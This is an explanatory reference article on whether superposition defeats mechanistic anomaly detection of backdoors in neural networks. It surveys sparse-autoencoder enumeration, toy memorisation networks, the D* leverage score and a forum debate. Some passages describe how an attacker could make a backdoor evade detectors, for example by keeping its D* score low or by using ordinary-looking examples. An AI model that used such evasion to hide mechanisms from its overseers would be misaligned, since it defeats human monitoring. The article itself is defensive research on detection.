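# Whether superposition defeats anomaly detection as it defeats feature enumeration

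## Features in superposition and two ways to look for a harmful one

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean. Much of the field assumes that a network represents a property of the input (that a text is in French, say, or mentions a dog) as a direction in the space of possible activations, so that a stronger presence of the property moves the activations further along that direction. Researchers call such a property a feature. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activations are simply the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

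Some of what a network builds out of its features could be harmful. The standard test case is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One way to look for harmful behaviour is feature enumeration, which means finding all of the network's features and checking each one for harm. Another is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means learning how the network normally arrives at its outputs and flagging any input on which it arrives at them differently, without having to name any features. Superposition is a geometrical obstacle to enumeration. Whether it also obstructs anomaly detection is less obvious and depends on some details of the geometry.

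### Why features overlap

A space with m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In superposition, a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

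Superposition makes features interfere with one another. Suppose every direction has length 1 and an observer measures feature i by projecting the activations onto wᵢ. The result is fᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of all the other active features, each multiplied by the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions that coincide. The interference is there even when feature i is absent.

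The survey uses the smallest possible case to explain why training would produce superposition. Two features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p. The first pushes the activation to +1 and the second to −1. Reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is right except when both are active, because they then cancel to zero and neither is detected. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the dimension is given to one feature and the other is dropped. Sharing therefore produces 1/500 as much error for features active once in a thousand inputs, but more error for features active more than half the time.

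Small trained networks behave as this arithmetic suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to compress 20 artificial features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the five most important at right angles to each other and discarded the rest. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, in directions no longer all at right angles. This required a ReLU at the output, a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero and so removes much of the interference. A purely linear version never represented the extra features.

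Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over from toy models to real networks, and the evidence is still indirect. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found the loss of open language models to be inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the power of 1 that strong superposition predicts in a toy model. This suggests that strong superposition occurs in real models, but another mechanism could produce a similar exponent.

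### Trying to list everything

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to make claims about all of a network's features, which a full list would allow. Such claims would be a large step towards showing that certain mechanisms do not exist, including ones nobody had thought to look for. For deception, the useful claim would be that no feature representing it takes part in certain computations. They did not expect a safe network to lack such a feature altogether, because a network that models the world has to represent unpleasant things.

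If each feature in a network lined up with a single neuron, one could find all the features by examining every neuron. If the features did not line up with neurons but were not in superposition, one could still find one feature's direction, remove it, and look for the next in what remains. Superposition makes this method fail too, because removing one feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

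The usual solution is sparse coding, which writes each activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a list called a dictionary. Researchers learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns each activation into a much longer list of mostly zero coefficients and then rebuilds the activation from them. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero.

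Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which about 12 million became active in a sample of ten million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It contained many convincing features but was plainly incomplete. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

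Rarity explains much of the shortfall. Across four kinds of concept (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one over the dictionary's number of live features. By that rule, a dictionary would need something like a billion live features before it had an entry for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This is a problem for safety because a backdoor's trigger could easily be that rare, or could be missing from the text used to train the dictionary. Other entries can still capture a concept in combination, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, but a reviewer who checks entries one at a time would not see the combination. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist in the model, and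 that finding them all with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

More computation would not settle whether a list of features is complete, because nobody knows what a complete list looks like. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there were and no way to tell when they had found them all. What counts as one feature also changes with the size of the dictionary, since a single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

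How well a dictionary rebuilds the activations is a poor measure of its completeness. This can be tested on synthetic data, where the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four autoencoder designs on such data. When feature frequencies were realistically uneven, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were among the most active. When all features were equally common, an easier setting, the best design recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery is possible in principle. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on a different synthetic problem, in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the fits recovered the whole dictionary.

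In real language models, the score can also mislead because a few enormous activation values dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which such values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that copies this direction and does badly on everything else still scores highly: one of theirs explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features from one training run had no match in a second run. Removing the dominant direction before training partly fixed this, raising the share of top features common to both runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

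A limit that is harder to engineer away arises when two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. An entangled mechanism, meaning a harmful one that uses benign features or directions that overlap with theirs, comes close to this case.

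### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual computation instead of trying to list a model's features. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it internally represents. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber swaps in a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Nobody could detect the swap from the prediction alone, but the computation behind it should differ.

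In the general formulation, f is a function that runs the model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear. The trusted set D contains inputs on which the model is assumed to work normally, and f varies over D around a mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, we want to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new. Suppose f averages 2 on D and equals 9 on x*, a deviation of 7. If the normal reasons account for 6.5 of that, there is little to worry about, but if they account for only 1, most of the deviation comes from some other mechanism.

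This is a different question from whether x* looks strange. A backdoor's trigger might be an everyday phrase in an ordinary request, which the model then handles in an unusual way. A question typed in capitals and full of spelling mistakes may resemble nothing in D, even though the model answers it the way it answers any other question. A filter that checks only inputs would miss the first case and wrongly flag the second.

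A drawback of this definition is that an anomaly need not be harmful, because "normal" means only "as on D". Christiano notes that if no trusted example includes an attempted robbery, a clever new defence of the diamond could look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras.

It also leaves open what a "reason" is, and this is most of the difficulty. ARC's answer relies on a formal notion of explanation for the network's whole computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a more practical method, which measures how far examples from the trusted set can account for the model's output on the new input and treats a failure to account for it as a warning sign. A cruder approach is to record the activations on D and flag any input whose activations look unlike them. None of these approaches requires a dictionary. But the crude one uses the same crowded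 activations that made enumeration hard, so superposition may still matter even when the features don't have to be named.

### What the detector has in hand

Arguments about hidden mechanisms easily slide between three tasks that give the defender quite different things to work with.

In attack detection, the defender judges one input while the model processes it. The defender has the model, a trusted set and the suspicious input. If that input triggers a backdoor, the harmful mechanism is active and contributes to the activations the defender inspects.

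Judging a model at rest means deciding whether it contains a backdoor without seeing the trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, entrants received models and had to say which ones had a backdoor, or reconstruct an input that would set it off. The defender doesn't know which input to try, so the backdoor may leave no trace in any activation the defender can produce.

The remaining task is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself, for instance before and after further training. The defender may still lack the trigger, but can look for what changed between the two versions instead of trying to identify every feature in the model.

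Christiano expected attack detection to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running, which he thought was likely to be very difficult. He gave no proof, but the reason is that the defender already has the offending input and only has to recognise it.

Feature enumeration, as Elhage and colleagues conceived it, tries to judge a model in advance, for every possible input. Mechanistic anomaly detection mostly judges inputs as they arrive. This is an easier task, and would be even in a network whose features never overlapped, so some of anomaly detection's apparent advantage has nothing to do with superposition. Its guarantee is also correspondingly weaker. If a detector works perfectly on every input it sees, then no backdoor has been triggered unnoticed, but the model may still contain one.

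### A running example

Some numbers help to show how loud interference is. The following example is this reference's own idealisation and describes no real network.

A layer with 4,096 dimensions might store 100,000 features in random directions, each with strength 1 when active. If each feature is active on 1 input in 1,000, about 100 are active at a time. Projecting the activations onto any fixed direction adds up the active features' overlaps with that direction. Each overlap is as likely to be positive as negative and has a mean square of 1/4096, the value Shi and colleagues give for directions spread roughly evenly. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to 100/4096, and their sum, the interference, has a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16.

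Suppose the chosen direction belongs to a harmful feature. When that feature is active, it adds 1 to the projection, about 6.4 times the standard deviation of the interference. An observer who knows the direction would be unlikely to miss it, even though the layer holds about 24 times as many features as it has dimensions. The total number of stored features barely affects the noise level, which is set by the number active at once.

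Using random directions makes little difference to the example. A lower bound in the survey shows that even the best arrangement of 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions would reduce the mean squared overlap by only about 4%. The independence assumption is more generous. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings tend to have neighbouring directions, and related features also tend to be active on the same inputs, so in a real model the interference along a given direction could be well above 0.16. The figure of 6.4 also depends on knowing the feature's direction, which the defender doesn't know for a harmful feature nobody has listed.

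## Toy networks: memorised examples stored among general features

A language model that can recite a passage word for word has to treat that passage as a special case. It could do this with a lookup table, in which one neuron fires for that passage and no other, but this would take a neuron for every passage. Superposition would need fewer neurons. The model never has to recite two passages at once, so the special cases could overlap without interfering. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) looked for this in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, in an Anthropic note titled *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. A memorised example isn't harmful, but it resembles a backdoor in that the network handles a rare input with a dedicated mechanism. The note is therefore an early test of whether such a mechanism is visible when it shares space with general features.

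### Storing examples or storing features

The artificial data have 10,000 features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten are active in a typical example. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every example to length 1. The network multiplies an example x by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h = Wx of only two numbers, then approximates the example as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. Two dimensions are far too few for 10,000 features, but they make it possible to plot everything. Henighan and colleagues trained on a fixed set of T examples and varied T, whereas Elhage and colleagues had used an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

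When the number of training examples, T, is small, the feature directions (the columns of W) are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples form the corners of a regular T-sided polygon. The network has stored the examples rather than the features. When T is large, five features form a pentagon and the network mostly ignores the other 9,995. In between, neither the features nor the examples form a regular shape, and the error on new examples rises and then falls as T grows, a pattern known as double descent.

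Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the note, found that networks switch to general features once each feature appears roughly ten times in the training set, however sparse the features are. His replication showed the same regimes with different boundaries. General features appeared at 20,000 examples in his networks and at 5,000 in the originals. Between the regimes, the error on new examples reached as high as 5,000 in his networks, compared with about 1.01 in the originals. Neither he nor the team could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, also found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions, and with an extra ReLU between the layers. The evidence that the two regimes exist looks fairly solid, but their exact boundaries remain uncertain.

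To measure how much room an example gets, the team defined its dimensionality as |h|² / Σⱼ(ĥ·hⱼ)², where ĥ is h rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples, including the example itself. The dimensionality is 1 if no other example has a component along ĥ. For a polygon with T corners, it is 2/T because the examples share the two dimensions equally.

### A repeated example takes a feature's place

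Jermyn then trained a network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, but with one example occurring five times. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth. When several examples were repeated, each replaced one feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and learned none of its usual general features. Two or three repeats of an example generally made no difference.

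His estimate of how many repeats are enough compares two gains. Let N be the number of features, p the chance that a feature is active, and A its typical strength when active. A feature occurs in about Tp examples, so learning it perfectly reduces the total error by about A × Tp. A single example has about Np active features, so memorising one that occurs R times reduces the error by about R × Np × A. Memorising is worth more when

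RNpA > ATp, or R > T/N.

The sparsity cancels out. The argument ignores constant factors, and in the trained networks the boundary lay near R = 0.4 T/N.

That line fits only when T/N is fairly large. When T/N was small, the networks needed more than T/N repeats. For 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, the line gives a threshold of 1.2 repeats, which is hard to reconcile with Jermyn's remark that two or three repeats usually changed nothing. The data are also noisy. Jermyn counted an example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1%, which he called a rough proxy. Some networks began to memorise the repeated example but lost it later in training.

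Dividing the rule by T shows that a special case must make up at least 0.4/N of the training set to be stored. With 10,000 features, that is one example in 25,000. The network can therefore store a special case that is much rarer than any single feature, because memorising it gets about ten features right at once.

### A score that names no feature

Chris Olah, one of the note's authors, tried to find memorised examples in a slightly more realistic network, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, that classified images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, but the training examples are known, so one can study how they share space in the network without needing a dictionary of features.

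Olah expected a memorised example in a real network to activate some general features as well, which would lower its dimensionality. He therefore let the direction vary and took the best one:

D*ᵢ = supᵥ (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ(v·hⱼ)².

The supremum is the highest value any direction v can give. D*, which Olah called maximal data dimensionality, is the largest share of the total squared reading that example i can account for along any one direction. It lies between 0 and 1.

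The best direction has an exact formula. Put the hidden vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and write G = HHᵀ. The denominator is then vᵀGv. If G is invertible, the substitution u = G^(1/2)v turns the ratio into

(u·G^(−1/2)hᵢ)² / |u|².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most |G^(−1/2)hᵢ|², and it reaches that value when u points along G^(−1/2)hᵢ. Therefore

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ,

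and the best direction is v = (HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ.

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive the same formula for feature directions instead of examples, and their version gives D* a concrete meaning. If we scale v so that its reading on example i is 1, the squared readings on all other examples add up to at least 1/D*ᵢ − 1, and the best direction achieves this minimum.

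D* is also close to the Mahalanobis distance, a familiar anomaly score. This is the distance from the mean μ of the normal activations, with each direction scaled by its normal variation. Its square is (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. D* measures from the origin instead of the mean and replaces the covariance with HHᵀ/T, the average products of the activations. So D* is the square of an uncentred Mahalanobis distance, divided by the number of examples, T. Olah noticed the connection and described D* as closely related to the likelihood of an example under a Gaussian fitted to the activations.

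The average score depends only on the size of the network and of the training set. Summing hᵢᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ over all examples gives the trace of (HHᵀ)⁻¹HHᵀ, which is the number of dimensions the hidden vectors span. That number is at most 512, so with 60,000 training images the average is at most 512/60,000, or about 0.0085.

Olah found that most images had roughly the same score, but a few, which tended to be strange-looking digits, scored almost 100 times higher. If the typical score is near the average, these outliers scored close to 0.85, and each would have almost a whole direction to itself. Along an outlier's best direction, the squared readings on all the other images would add up to about 0.18 times the squared reading on the outlier. For an average image, they would add up to about 116 times its own.

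This is an omnibus test, which checks for a departure in any direction rather than in one chosen in advance. It is somewhat less sensitive than a probe along a known direction.

Olah suggested that the result could count as an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, but he didn't think every special case would be so easy to find. He wrote that, if anything, the result might be a hint that anomaly detection will be harder than expected, because superposition could hide the anomaly. Contributors to the Alignment Forum have since disputed its implications.

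The formula shows one way it could happen. Along each principal axis of HHᵀ, a component of size a adds a²/(Tσ²) to the score, where σ is the root-mean-square reading along that axis over the training set. The same component adds 100 times as much along an axis where σ is 0.1 as along one where σ is 1. A mechanism that writes to a direction with small σ will therefore stand out, while one that reuses directions with large σ may add very little to the score. Packing many features into few dimensions tends to leave fewer directions with small σ.

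### Strange handwriting or strange processing

The network may have memorised the MNIST outliers, or they may be odd images that produce odd activations in the hidden layer. Only memorisation would be an anomaly in the mechanism, and the evidence in Hobbhahn's post *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension* makes the other explanation hard to rule out.

Hobbhahn reproduced the D* curve on 50,000 MNIST images with only small differences. Networks trained from different random starting points ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87. But the untrained network also produced a curve of almost the same shape and ranked the images in much the same order. A network with random weights hasn't memorised anything, so a high D* can't by itself show that training created a special case. Hobbhahn had no good explanation for this, though he remained convinced that the metric captures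 something meaningful. He had also expected the training images that the network misclassified to score low, but they were spread almost evenly over the range of scores.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the simpler dimensionality measure, which omits the supremum, in deeper networks. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels follow no general rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising. A measure of memorisation should therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, but this one did not. D* might have done better, since it was designed for examples that mix memorised and general features, but the result is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the polygons.

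The score is also sensitive to the size of the activations. Without rescaling, the network treated thick digits as exceptions because they contain more ink. Olah had avoided this by rescaling every image to the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes a related problem in larger image classifiers, where large differences in the length of the activation vectors violate the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis distance. Rescaling the activations to length 1 consistently improved detection across 44 models.

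Olah and Hobbhahn found D* by numerical search, and Hobbhahn warns that stopping the search too early gives a curve that looks interpretable but is wrong. He checked whether the scores added up to the number of neurons that were ever active, as the trace identity requires. Using the exact formula avoids the search.

A better test would compare memorised examples with equally strange ones that weren't in the network's training data. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The experiment used two models trained on the same 10,000 small photographs, plus different extra images for each. The extra images came from four sources, ranging from similar photographs to coloured handwritten digits, and each was repeated a chosen number of times in the training data. The baseline was a set of images from the same sources that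 neither model was trained on.

An extra image had to appear about eight times in the training data before a copy turned up among 100,000 generated samples, regardless of its source. An internal measure of memorisation could detect the most atypical images after a single appearance, but needed more copies of the ordinary-looking ones. This is good evidence that a network can contain a detectable trace of something its ordinary outputs don't reveal. It also suggests that the trace is easiest to find when the memorised example looks least like the rest of the data, so an attacker could make detection harder by choosing ordinary-looking examples.

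D* is also weak as a backdoor detector when the special case occurs often in the reference data. If k training examples have the same hidden vector, they all give the same reading along any direction v, so none can account for more than 1/k of the total, and D* is at most 1/k. In the MNIST setting, if more than 117 training examples share a hidden vector, none of them can score above 512/60,000, however unusually the network treats them. A planted backdoor could easily have that many training examples.

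The remedy is to compute HHᵀ from a trusted set with no triggered inputs, as mechanistic anomaly detection already does. A new input's score then has no upper limit, because the input is no longer in the data it is scored against.

### When functions share neurons

The toy networks so far only store an example and rebuild it, whereas a backdoor must recognise a trigger and change the output. If networks can also compute more functions than they have neurons, the harmful computation could share its neurons with many benign ones.

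Training a small network to do this has been surprisingly hard. An earlier toy model appeared to succeed, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it didn't. The model's advantage came from a connection around the hidden layer, which in effect mixed different inputs in the training target. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection and trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. It computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily.

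Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. It is therefore much easier to identify which function is running from the whole group of active neurons than from any one of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values produced by one input to the neurons belonging to another input. The strongest output was always the one belonging to the new neurons. So a function can share all its neurons with other functions and still produce a distinctive pattern across them.

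It is unclear whether an omnibus test would notice a rare pattern of this kind. D* accounts for joint activity only through HHᵀ, which contains the average product of each pair of neurons. That might be enough for a group of neurons that seldom fire together, but less so for a function spread more widely. The toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), which had to compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs, spread each computation over as many neurons as possible because this reduced its errors.

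*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closest to a detection test. It revisits the storage networks of Elhage and colleagues, which held 16 or 17 features in 5 dimensions, or 41 to 46 in 20. Checking only whether each hidden value was positive or negative identified the active features with 88–100% accuracy, as good as the network's own decoder. But the test matched each sign pattern against those of known features, so it shows that superposition doesn't stop a defender who already has a list of the features. None of these experiments added a rare unlisted function and looked for it with an anomaly detector.

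### How far the toy results carry

Using only two dimensions probably makes the memorised example unusually conspicuous. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied much the same toy network, again with 10,000 features, at a range of widths. Narrow networks gave a direction to only some features, even when all features were equally common, while wide networks gave one to every feature. The width at which this changes grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For Henighan and colleagues' data, with n = 10,000 and E = 10, this comes to about 69, up to a constant factor, whereas their networks had a width of 2.

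Below the critical width, the network has room for only a few features, so a repeated example has to displace one to be stored. Once stored, it is as prominent as any learned feature. Above the critical width, a special case might be stored without displacing anything, which would presumably leave a smaller trace. The way error falls with width in language models suggests that the second situation is more realistic, but Guo and colleagues didn't plant any repeated examples. They also found that rare features are the last to get a direction, so a network slightly too narrow may not represent a rare special case at all.

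Toy results at high sparsity also depend on training for long enough. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions had room to give every feature its own dimension, but they appeared to put 82% of their features in superposition when each feature was absent 99% of the time. The networks were under-trained, because rare features contribute to few updates. Henighan and colleagues used even sparser data, but they trained for 50,000 updates on the full data set and said that this seemed important to their results.

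The more basic difficulty is that a memorised example is a poor stand-in for an entangled mechanism. Jermyn's repeated example replaced a feature in the pentagon, but a harmful mechanism could leave the benign features in place and use them, so much of its activity would look normal. The toy networks also were not trained to hide what they had memorised, whereas an attacker who knows about D* could train a backdoor to keep its D* score low.

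## Does detecting a hidden feature amount to decoding superposition?

After Henighan and colleagues published their note in January 2023, users of the forum LessWrong discussed what it meant for anomaly detection. Jermyn's networks had stored a repeated example alongside general features, and Olah thought it would be very hard to tell this hard-coded special case from the normal mechanisms without understanding the superposition. If superposition is widespread, he wrote, mechanistic anomaly detection "will require solving superposition". He also guessed that superposition was the hardest problem in interpretability, in which case anomaly detection would probably not be much easier than interpretability as a whole. He stressed that all of this was very uncertain.

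"Solving superposition" here has the meaning Elhage and colleagues gave it, which covers any method that lets researchers enumerate a network's features. So if Olah is right, anomaly detection only postpones the problem of enumerating them.

### What a detector has to know

A contributor working on anomaly detection disagreed, but admitted some confusion about the question. They argued that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, already finds weights that use activations with features in superposition, without anyone listing those features. Gradient descent might therefore also find an explanation of how the weights work that leaves the features implicit. They conceded that this exact argument doesn't quite succeed.

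Olah answered that any method would have to do something equivalent to solving superposition, even if it wasn't described in terms of features. He imagined one backdoor feature in superposition with many benign ones. A detector has to distinguish the backdoor feature firing from benign features combining in an unusual way. Anyone who knows which inputs a feature fires on can easily learn the sparse code, so the detector could be turned into a solution to superposition.

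The contributor replied that a working detector only has to reveal whether atypical features have fired, "but not which atypical features" or what directions they use. The method would search for an explanation that accounts for the model's behaviour on the trusted set but not on the new input. If it finds one, the input is anomalous. Such an explanation might reveal the directions the model uses, but the contributor thought that in general it probably wouldn't.

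This reply describes what a detector would have to output but doesn't show that anyone can build one. Searching for a new explanation for every input would be very inefficient, though one could perhaps learn a base explanation once and adjust it for each input. What should count as an explanation is also an open question. ARC named causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as a candidate alongside its own work on heuristic arguments.

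The two writers disagree partly because they assume different detectors. Olah's argument starts from knowing when a particular feature fires, whereas the contributor's detector reports only that something atypical fired. That is less information, and how much less depends on how often the detector flags something.

### The ambiguity in two dimensions

Olah illustrated his worry with Jermyn's two-dimensional network. The calculation below is original to this reference and slightly idealises that network. Four general features are represented by unit vectors at 0°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and the special case by a unit vector at 72°, the remaining corner of a regular pentagon.

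Suppose the features at 0° and 144° are both active with strength 1. Their sum is

(1 + cos 144°, sin 144°) ≈ (0.19, 0.59),

a vector of length 0.62 at an angle of 72°. The special case, active with strength 0.62, produces exactly the same vector. No test of these two numbers can tell which of the two happened.

Only the firing rates favour one reading over the other. Each general feature is active on 1 input in 1,000, so a given pair are both active on about 1 in 1,000,000. The repeated example made up 5 of the 30,000 training examples, or 1 in 6,000. If these were the only ways to produce the vector, the special case would be about 167 times as likely as the pair, which so far supports Olah. Sparse coding relies on a similar assumption when it prefers an explanation with one active feature to one with two.

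However, a defender with a trusted set doesn't need to know the features. If the trusted set contains no special cases, its activations land on this spot about once in a million inputs. The defender can count them, see that the spot is nearly empty, and flag any new input that lands there. This will raise a false alarm on the rare occasions when the pair does coincide.

The special case is also easier to recognise when it is strong. If no feature's strength exceeds 1, the general features cannot produce a reading above 0.62 along the 72° direction, so the reading from a special case at full strength can't be mistaken for theirs. Olah acknowledged that the problem is fairly easy in the plane because of its geometry, but he was worried about the general case.

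The running example, with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, differs from the plane in two ways. Counting no longer works, because there are about 10³⁴² ways to choose 100 active features and practically every input has a combination nobody has seen before. Accidental imitation also becomes very rare. To imitate a hidden feature of strength 1, the benign features would have to add up to 1 along its direction, where their sum usually varies by about 0.16. With independent features, this happens on fewer than one input in a billion. The plane therefore makes imitation look too easy, but in a large network it is harder to know which of the countless possible directions to check.

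Another commenter questioned whether any one set of features is the real one. When a network has seen fewer examples than there are features, a description with one feature per example accounts for the training data equally well and uses fewer features. Olah replied that in the toy experiments only the general features did better than random on new data, but he agreed that the other description could be a very reasonable hypothesis given the network's training data. This is a problem for anyone who wants the true list of features, but it matters less for anomaly detection, which only has to decide whether something also happens on the trusted set.

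### What a defender can learn from alarms

We can use the running example to test Olah's claim that a detector leads easily to a sparse code. This analysis is also original to this reference. Suppose a perfect detector flags m inputs, and the same hidden feature is active with strength 1 on all of them. The defender doesn't know the feature's direction, u.

Each flagged activation is u plus about 100 benign features. The benign features point in nearly unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to about 100, against 1 for u. The defender subtracts the mean of the trusted activations from each flagged one and then averages the results. The hidden feature contributes u every time and survives the averaging, while the squared length of the benign part shrinks to about 100/m. The cosine of the angle between the average and u is therefore about

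√(1/(1 + 100/m)).

A cosine of 1 means the defender has found the direction exactly. The table's last column gives the strength of the hidden feature's signal, in standard deviations of the interference, when the defender uses the average as a probe on new inputs. A probe along the exact direction would reach 6.4.

| Alarms, m | Cosine with the hidden direction | Signal on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
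| 1 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 6.1 |

After 1,000 alarms, the defender has a probe almost as good as the ideal one, so Olah is right that detecting a feature makes it easy to learn when the anomaly keeps recurring. After a single alarm, the defender knows that something happened but has almost no idea of the feature's direction, as the other contributor described.

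Some uses of anomaly detection would produce many alarms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies detectors that flag anomalous training signals for people to investigate or discard, and a fault in the training data could easily recur thousands of times. A backdoor that an attacker means to use once might produce only one alarm.

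Even then, the defender has the flagged input and can try to make the anomaly recur. They could rewrite the input in many ways, keep the versions that still set off the alarm, and average their activations. But those versions will share other features besides the hidden one. If ten benign features of strength 1 are active in every version, they remain in the average, and its cosine with the hidden feature can't rise above 0.30 no matter how many versions the defender makes. Deleting parts of the input until the alarm stops might work better, since the last deletion would point to the trigger.

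The figures in the table also depend on every alarm being genuine. If half are false and otherwise look like ordinary inputs, the defender needs four times as many alarms to reach the same cosine.

Several hidden features cause a worse problem, because the detector doesn't identify which of them fired. With ten equally common features, the average approaches a blend of all ten directions, and its cosine with any one of them levels off at about 0.32. The defender would first have to sort the alarms by cause. Two alarms with the same cause have an inner product about 1 higher than two with different causes, but the benign features add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so comparing pairs isn't enough. The defender needs a method that uses all the alarms together, which amounts to sparse coding on a small scale.

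Repetition also helps detection itself. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that evaluate whole batches of test data perform better than methods that judge one input at a time. We would expect this if each input contains only a weak trace of the anomaly, although superposition is only one possible reason for a weak trace.

### Could the same trick recover the benign features?

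Knowing the hidden direction falls far short of solving superposition. A detector fitted to the full trusted set never fires on the 100,000 benign features, so its alarms provide no information about them. If the defender keeps that detector fixed, even a perfect record of alarms will never produce a list of the network's features.

Olah's argument becomes stronger if the defender can refit the detector on any trusted set they like, because a benign feature becomes anomalous when the trusted set omits it. In the running example, a random set of 12,000 inputs misses each feature with probability 0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. On average it misses 0.6 of the 100,000 features, and about a third of such sets miss exactly one. A perfect detector fitted to a set that misses exactly one feature would fire whenever that feature was active. After a million further inputs, the defender would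 have about 1,000 alarms, enough to estimate the feature's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true one. With enough random sets, every feature would eventually be the only one missing from some set.

So a detector that never misses a single unfamiliar feature, whatever the trusted set, would solve superposition in this idealised network. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will build one without also being able to enumerate features. It is much weaker evidence against a detector that works on one trusted set, or that detects only large departures, because the construction needs a detector that reliably flags single features among about a hundred others.

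The construction also relies on all features being equally common. If one feature is active on a tenth of inputs, a random set large enough to include the rarer features will almost never leave it out. The construction also could never separate features that always occur together, a limit it shares with reconstruction methods.

Even where the construction works, it produces directions without showing what they mean. This matters for Olah's further conclusion that anomaly detection probably isn't much easier than interpretability as a whole. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels take a different view. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a post in their Alignment Forum series *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes anomaly detection as similar to mechanistic interpretability but without requiring human understanding. A detector doesn't have to work out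 what each direction represents, which could be a large part of the work for a network with millions of features.

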